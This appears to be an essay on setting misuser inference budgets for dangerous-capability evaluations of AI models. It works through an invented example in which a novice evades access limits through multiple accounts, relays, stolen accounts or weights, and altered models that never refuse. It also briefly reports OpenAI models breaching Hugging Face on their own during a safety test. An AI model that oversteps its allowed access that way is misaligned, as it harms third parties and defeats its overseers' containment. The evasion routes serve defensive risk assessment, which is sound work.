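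In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that companies revise their frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of inference. In the slides, he also asks evaluators to project results beyond the budgets they can test. Outsiders could then check a framework's promise to match the misuser, because the company would have to state the budget it assumes, show how the model performs up to the tested limit, and estimate its performance from there to the assumed budget.

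### What testing at a misuser's budget would cost

The practical objection to Brown is that no developer can test every release at the budget of a state. AISI's comparison of human time and agent tokens used 78 of its cyber tasks, which makes a convenient example. This is what it would cost to spend a misuser's whole budget once on each task:

| Budget per task | Cost for 78 tasks |
|---|---|
| $100, Brown's upper figure for current tests | $7,800 |
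| $30,000, a novice | $2.3 million |
| $1 million, a criminal group | $78 million |
| $10 million, a state | $780 million |

Most developers cannot afford to spend $780 million on one set of tests for one model, and they would have to spend it again for the next model. OpenAI already says it relies on quick automated tests, with slower "deep dives" to check them, partly because it is releasing models more often.

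Time limits testing as well as money. Brown acknowledges that if a model can work on a task for months, the only sure way to learn what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. By then the developer may have a newer model ready. He gets around this by projecting the results, which adds uncertainty that a full test would not have.

The objection is strong against testing at a state's budget, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford $2.3 million to learn what a novice could do. It could spend much less by testing only the tasks where the model's results are still improving. Ten such tasks would cost $300,000, which is still more than the sums Brown describes as typical.

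An occasional test at a much higher budget would also give early warning. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a ten-thousandfold drop. Epoch AI estimates a much slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, at which the same drop would take four to six years. Even at fivefold a year, a $1 million attack would fall within a novice's $30,000 budget in a little over two years. The provider of a hosted model could use that time to tighten access, but the developer of an open model would need the warning before publishing the weights.

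## Setting and checking the assumed budget for each release mode

One set of expensive tests can inform several release decisions, because an assessor can test the model once and look up its success rate at the budget each kind of release would allow. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the misuser and the task.
2. Measure the capability curve without access limits.
3. Work out the misuser's budget for each release mode.
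4. Read the curve at each budget.
5. Vary the assumptions with the weakest evidence.
6. Record what would force a revision.

Measuring the curve and reading it are separate steps because the curve depends on the model, while the budget depends on how the model is released. If a provider raises a spending cap, the curve stays the same and the assessor only has to read it at a different point. If the developer releases a new model on the same terms, the assessor can keep the budgets but has to measure the curve again. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, makes a similar distinction by treating dangerous capability as a potential and actual harm as also depending on the deployment, the user's intent and any output filtering. A company that tests its model behind its own rate limits gets a score that combines the model's capability with the effect of those limits, and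 can't tell how the score would change under different ones.

The separation isn't perfect. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model and shift the curve, so an open release needs a second curve for an altered version. Safeguards also waste more tokens on some steps of an attack than on others. If a filter reliably blocks a step the attack requires, no budget is large enough to complete it, and multiplying the budget by a useful share of 0.5 will overstate the risk.

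### Choosing the misuser and the task

Most developers describe their misusers too vaguely for anyone to calculate a budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. The most specific description came from Magic, whose 2024 policy considers a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies use phrases such as "well-resourced" or "terrorists". DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish open weights, have largely not described their misusers.

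Zhang proposes describing a misuser by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang draws on the costs of real attacks to set the levels for money. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. A budget of $30,000 is therefore realistic for most plots, but an assessment limited to it leaves out some of the worst.

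The evidence on time suggests that 60 days is rather short. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, the boundaries between quarters fell at about 20, 95 and 285 days of planning, so more than half took longer than 60 days. (Zhang also describes 20 to 95 days as the interquartile range, which doesn't fit those boundaries.)

The assessor also has to specify the task. NIST's draft guidance recommends listing every task in the chain that leads to the harm and how the model could help with each. This list shows which tasks use tokens and which require other spending, such as on laboratory equipment.

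### How far to run the test

To measure the curve, testers remove the rate limits and spending caps, use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and give it good agent software. They still have to contain the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI models, acting on their own, breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety test that July.

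The test should also give the agent the same feedback that the misuser could give it. McFadyen and colleagues let models answer each question in Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly. Scores rose by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. A curve measured with feedback suits hacking but would overstate what a novice could get from a model in biology.

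An agent may also work differently when it knows how much it can spend. METR points out in a review of ways to measure capability that someone expecting to work for a week will choose a different strategy from someone with a day. If small-budget results are taken from the early part of a long run, they may therefore differ from the results of agents told to expect a small budget.

Testers also have to decide how much to spend, and they have three main methods. The simplest is to give every model the same fixed budget, which makes results easy to compare. But a low budget can lead testers to underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving. AISI found that the trend in the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

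Another method bases the budget on the cost of human work. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human experts needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it estimated their horizons at between zero and $3,000.

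By the same reasoning, the agent's budget in a misuse test could reasonably match the cost of hiring an expert. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the 20 hours an expert needs for "The Last Ones" would cost $3,000, enough for 35 of the $85 attempts that AISI ran with Claude Opus models. A budget below the human cost is therefore a useful warning that a test was too small. But the human cost is a poor estimate of what a misuser would spend, because a novice can't openly hire a hacker or a virologist at the normal wage and might spend far more on a model.

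The method also stops working if models improve so much that agents beat humans at every budget, because the two curves then never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. According to METR's review, comparing what humans and agents each cost to reach a given score would still work. Ord raises the opposite possibility, that the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do. In that case, a budget set by human cost could end a test before the model reached its best result.

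The third method is AISI's "minimum informative budget", which AISI is still working to define. It involves raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used a related rule for overall scores, treating a curve as flat when it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. They warn that limits on time or number of turns can make a curve look flat when the model could have gone further.

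None of these methods estimates how much inference a misuser can obtain, and METR's review doesn't recommend one. For misuse, a sensible rule is to test until the curve flattens or until spending reaches the largest budget a misuser would have under any release mode being considered, whichever comes first. The assessor therefore needs a rough budget for each release mode before testing begins. If the testers can't afford to go that far, they can extrapolate the curve, but they should mark where the measurements end. Axios describes rising computing costs as one of the pressures on testers, so many assessments will probably have to rely on extrapolation.

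### One model released in three ways

Suppose a company deciding how to release a new model is worried about a novice with $30,000 and 60 days. Hosted tokens for agent work cost $1 per million, so the money would buy 30 billion. If the access limits hold, the novice will reach them before running out of money. All the figures are invented.

With a verified API, the novice opens two accounts, each of which can use 50 million tokens a day and lasts five days. Without verification, the novice opens 20 accounts, and each lasts ten days. In both cases, half of the tokens are useful. With open weights, the novice rents eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, which together process 5,000 tokens a second, and runs an altered version of the model that never refuses.

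The tests show a 5% success rate at 250 million useful tokens and a gain of 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase:

**Success rate = 5% + 8 points × log₁₀(useful tokens / 250 million)**

| Release mode | Calculation | Useful tokens | Cost to the novice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified API | 2 accounts × 50 million × 5 days × 0.5 | 250 million | $500 | 5% |
| Unverified API | 20 accounts × 50 million × 10 days × 0.5 | 5 billion | $10,000 | 15% |
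| Open weights | 5,000 tokens a second for 60 days | 26 billion | $28,800 | 21% |

The novice gets 104 times as many useful tokens from open weights as from the verified API, but the success rate is only about four times as high. The largest difference in success rate is between the two hosted modes. Verification lowers the rate by roughly 10 points, of which 8 come from reducing the number of accounts from 20 to two and the rest from banning accounts after five days instead of ten. If the company can get good evidence for only one of these numbers, it should choose the number of accounts.

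These are total success rates. To find the added risk, the assessor has to subtract what the novice could already do with other models.

The meaning of the 5% also matters a great deal. In the table, it is assumed to be the share of different tasks that the model solves within the whole budget, counting every attempt. It could instead be the chance that one attempt at a single task succeeds. In that case, if each attempt used 250 million useful tokens and the attempts were independent, the unverified API would allow 20 attempts and a 64% chance of at least one success. Open weights would allow 104 attempts and a chance above 99%.

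McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solve it, then measure how often attempts at those tasks succeed. A model that solves one task in 20 every time and one that solves every task one time in 20 have the same average score, but extra attempts make only the second much more dangerous. Attempts may not be independent, though. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, which covers a talk by Noam Brown, warns that repeated samples can make the same mistake. Assessors should therefore run repeated attempts at the same tasks instead of relying only on the formula for independent attempts.

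### If the verified user buys from a relay

The verified novice has spent $500 and still has $29,500. Suppose a relay sells the same model at half the official price. The remaining money then buys 59 billion tokens. If half of those are useful, the novice's total is nearly 30 billion useful tokens, and the success rate rises from 5% to 22%, slightly above the rate for open weights.

Spending only $3,000 of the $29,500 at a relay would raise the novice's success rate to 14%, close to the rate for the unverified API. The relay might secretly send half of the requests to a useless substitute, but the full $29,500 would still buy 15 billion useful tokens and give the novice a success rate of 19%.

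This calculation assumes the relay has the model, which requires accounts that have passed the identity check. If no relay can keep such accounts open, the 5% figure still applies. Some novices won't know about relays or trust them. If a third of novices would buy from a relay, the average success rate across all novices would be about 11%. The company should report the assumed share separately, because the average hides a large difference between novices who use relays and those who don't.

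### Partner-only release and stolen weights

If the company gives the model only to selected partners, the novice needs a stolen partner account. Thieves have charged $100,000 a day to some stolen accounts, and one day at that rate would buy 100 billion tokens in this case. If 90% of those tokens were useful, because partners have fewer safeguards, the formula gives a success rate of about 25%. That success rate is an extrapolation if the company tested only up to 26 billion tokens.

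If the novice has a one-in-50 chance of getting such an account, the stolen account adds about half a percentage point to the novice's overall chance of success. The assessor has to read the curve for each case before averaging, because most novices have nothing and a few have 90 billion useful tokens. Averaging the budgets first would give 1.8 billion useful tokens, which no novice has, and a success rate of 12%.

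If this novice obtained stolen weights, the success rate would be 21%, the same as for open weights. Estimating who could steal them is harder. NIST's draft recommends considering the thief's motives and sophistication, the threat from insiders, and the results of test break-ins. Zhang quotes an earlier Google DeepMind framework, according to which the people who would gain the most help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt at theft.

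That is reasonable for a lone novice, but a state that could steal the weights would also have more to spend. With $10 million, it could rent about 2,800 GPUs for 60 days and process 9 trillion tokens. The formula gives a success rate of 41%, but this estimate is not very reliable because it extrapolates the line to about 350 times the open-weight budget. A thief could also publish the weights, and the novice would then have the open-weight budget without stealing them.

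### Varying the weakest assumptions

On this curve, doubling any number in the calculation adds about 2.4 points if that number affects the binding limit, so the assumptions that could be wrong by a large factor deserve the most attention. For the verified API, the number of accounts could be 20 instead of two, which would add 8 points. Accounts that lasted all 60 days instead of five would add nearly 9.

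Other assumptions matter less than they seem to. Giving the novice 95 days wouldn't change either hosted result, because all the accounts would already be gone. It would barely change the open-weight result, because rent would use up the $30,000 in 62.5 days.

For open weights, the most important assumption is how much the success rate rises with inference spending. A gain of 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending would give a success rate of 13%, and a gain of 12 points would give 29%. More testing can narrow that range, while the number of API accounts a misuser can hold depends on how well the provider's checks work.

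The assessor should also ask whether the novice could spend the whole $30,000 on tokens. In most of the agent runs in METR's study, running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. If the novice had to spend 80% of the money on equipment and materials, only $6,000 would remain for GPUs. The open-weight budget would fall to 5.4 billion tokens and the success rate to 16%. The verified novice would still have plenty of money for the two accounts.

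### Whether the budget should depend on access

The company could instead assume one high budget for all release modes, rather than work out a separate budget for each. It would then treat every release as if the novice had 26 billion useful tokens and a 21% chance of success.

Adjusting the budget to access is more accurate when the limits hold. If a verified novice can get only 250 million useful tokens, a single high budget overstates the success rate by a factor of four, and the company might withhold a model it could safely offer. The company would also have little reason to pay for identity checks, because they wouldn't change the assessment's result. The EU's Code of Practice leans towards adjustment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code asks for tests that also fit the model's expected use, and lists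 rate limits among the things testers can adapt.

The case for one high budget is that access limits can fail or change after the assessment. The novice might buy from a relay, someone might steal the weights, or the provider might raise its limits as it adds computing capacity. A single budget is also harder to manipulate, because a company that estimates how many accounts a misuser can open has an incentive to choose a small number. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* similarly calls for tests with and without safeguards, because the results without them show what could happen if someone found a jailbreak or obtained the weights.

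Applying one high budget to every release mode makes a verified API look as dangerous as open weights, so the company can't compare their risks when choosing between them. It is better to test the model at the high budget and let the company claim a lower one only where it can show that a limit works. Before counting access limits, $30,000 buys 30 billion hosted tokens, half of them useful, for a success rate of 19%. To claim a reduction to 5%, the company would need evidence that its limits hold, such as test purchases from relays. Without that evidence, it would have to plan for 19%, and for more if relays offered a discount.

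### Deciding in advance what would change the answer

Suppose the company will release the model only if the novice's success rate stays below 10%. On this curve, the rate reaches 10% at about 1.05 billion useful tokens. The verified API gives the novice 250 million, so the company can approve it for now. It can also work out what would reverse the decision:

- the two accounts last 21 days instead of five
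- the novice opens nine accounts instead of two
- the novice spends about $800 at a half-price relay

The relay purchase is the most worrying because $800 is a small part of the novice's money. The company should check whether relays can obtain verified accounts, both before launch and regularly afterwards. It should also take a new reading from the curve after events such as a higher rate limit, a universal jailbreak or a fall in token prices. Better agent software moves the curve itself, so the company should then run new tests.

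Zhang recommends specifying the misuser before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This makes it harder for a company to see the curve and then choose a budget that gives an acceptable answer. The company can still correct the budget later, but a reviewer can ask why.

Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* argues for labelling every safety claim with its conditions. In this case, the company should say that it expects a 5% success rate from a novice with 250 million useful tokens, two verified accounts and no access to a relay, rather than simply that the model is safe for novices. NIST's draft recommends keeping a record of how earlier risk estimates compared with the actual effects of similar models. If fraudulent accounts lasted 20 days after the last launch, the company needs a good reason to assume they will last only five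 days after the next one.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can first divide the assumed spending by the number of tokens it is supposed to buy. If the result matches the provider's list price for output, the assessor has probably ignored cached text and resale discounts. At $40 per million tokens, $30,000 buys only 750 million tokens. Using that price in the case above would lower the success rate for the unverified API from 15% to about 6%, with no change in the model or the novice.

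Published rate limits apply to each account, but assessors can easily mistake them for limits on a person. If the assessment assumed one account per person, the unverified API would give the novice 250 million useful tokens and appear as safe as the verified one. The reviewer should ask where the number of accounts came from. Good evidence would be a count of banned accounts that investigators traced to the same person, or the results of a team that tried to open as many accounts as it could. The provider's terms of service aren't enough, since a misuser can break them.

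When a report gives only a token limit per attempt, the reviewer should multiply it by the number of attempts and compare the result with the assumed budget. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects a misuser's time and money. In this case, with 50 million useful tokens per attempt, pass@5 corresponds to the verified budget and pass@100 to the unverified one. Open weights would allow about 520 attempts, so neither pass@5 nor pass@100 would be enough to support an open release.

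For open weights, the reviewer should check that the assessment doesn't apply today's GPU price to years of future use. If the cost of running this model halved each year, $28,800 would buy eight times as many tokens after three years, and the success rate would rise from 21% to 28%. An assessment of the verified API doesn't need this correction as long as the number and lifetime of the accounts limit the novice.

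A less obvious error is to count the safeguards twice. If the company measured its curve on a version that refuses harmful requests, the results already include some of the tokens that refusals waste. Multiplying the budget by a useful share of 0.5 then subtracts those tokens again and can lower the success rate by up to 2.4 points. The reviewer should check which version the company tested and apply the useful share only if its safeguards were switched off.
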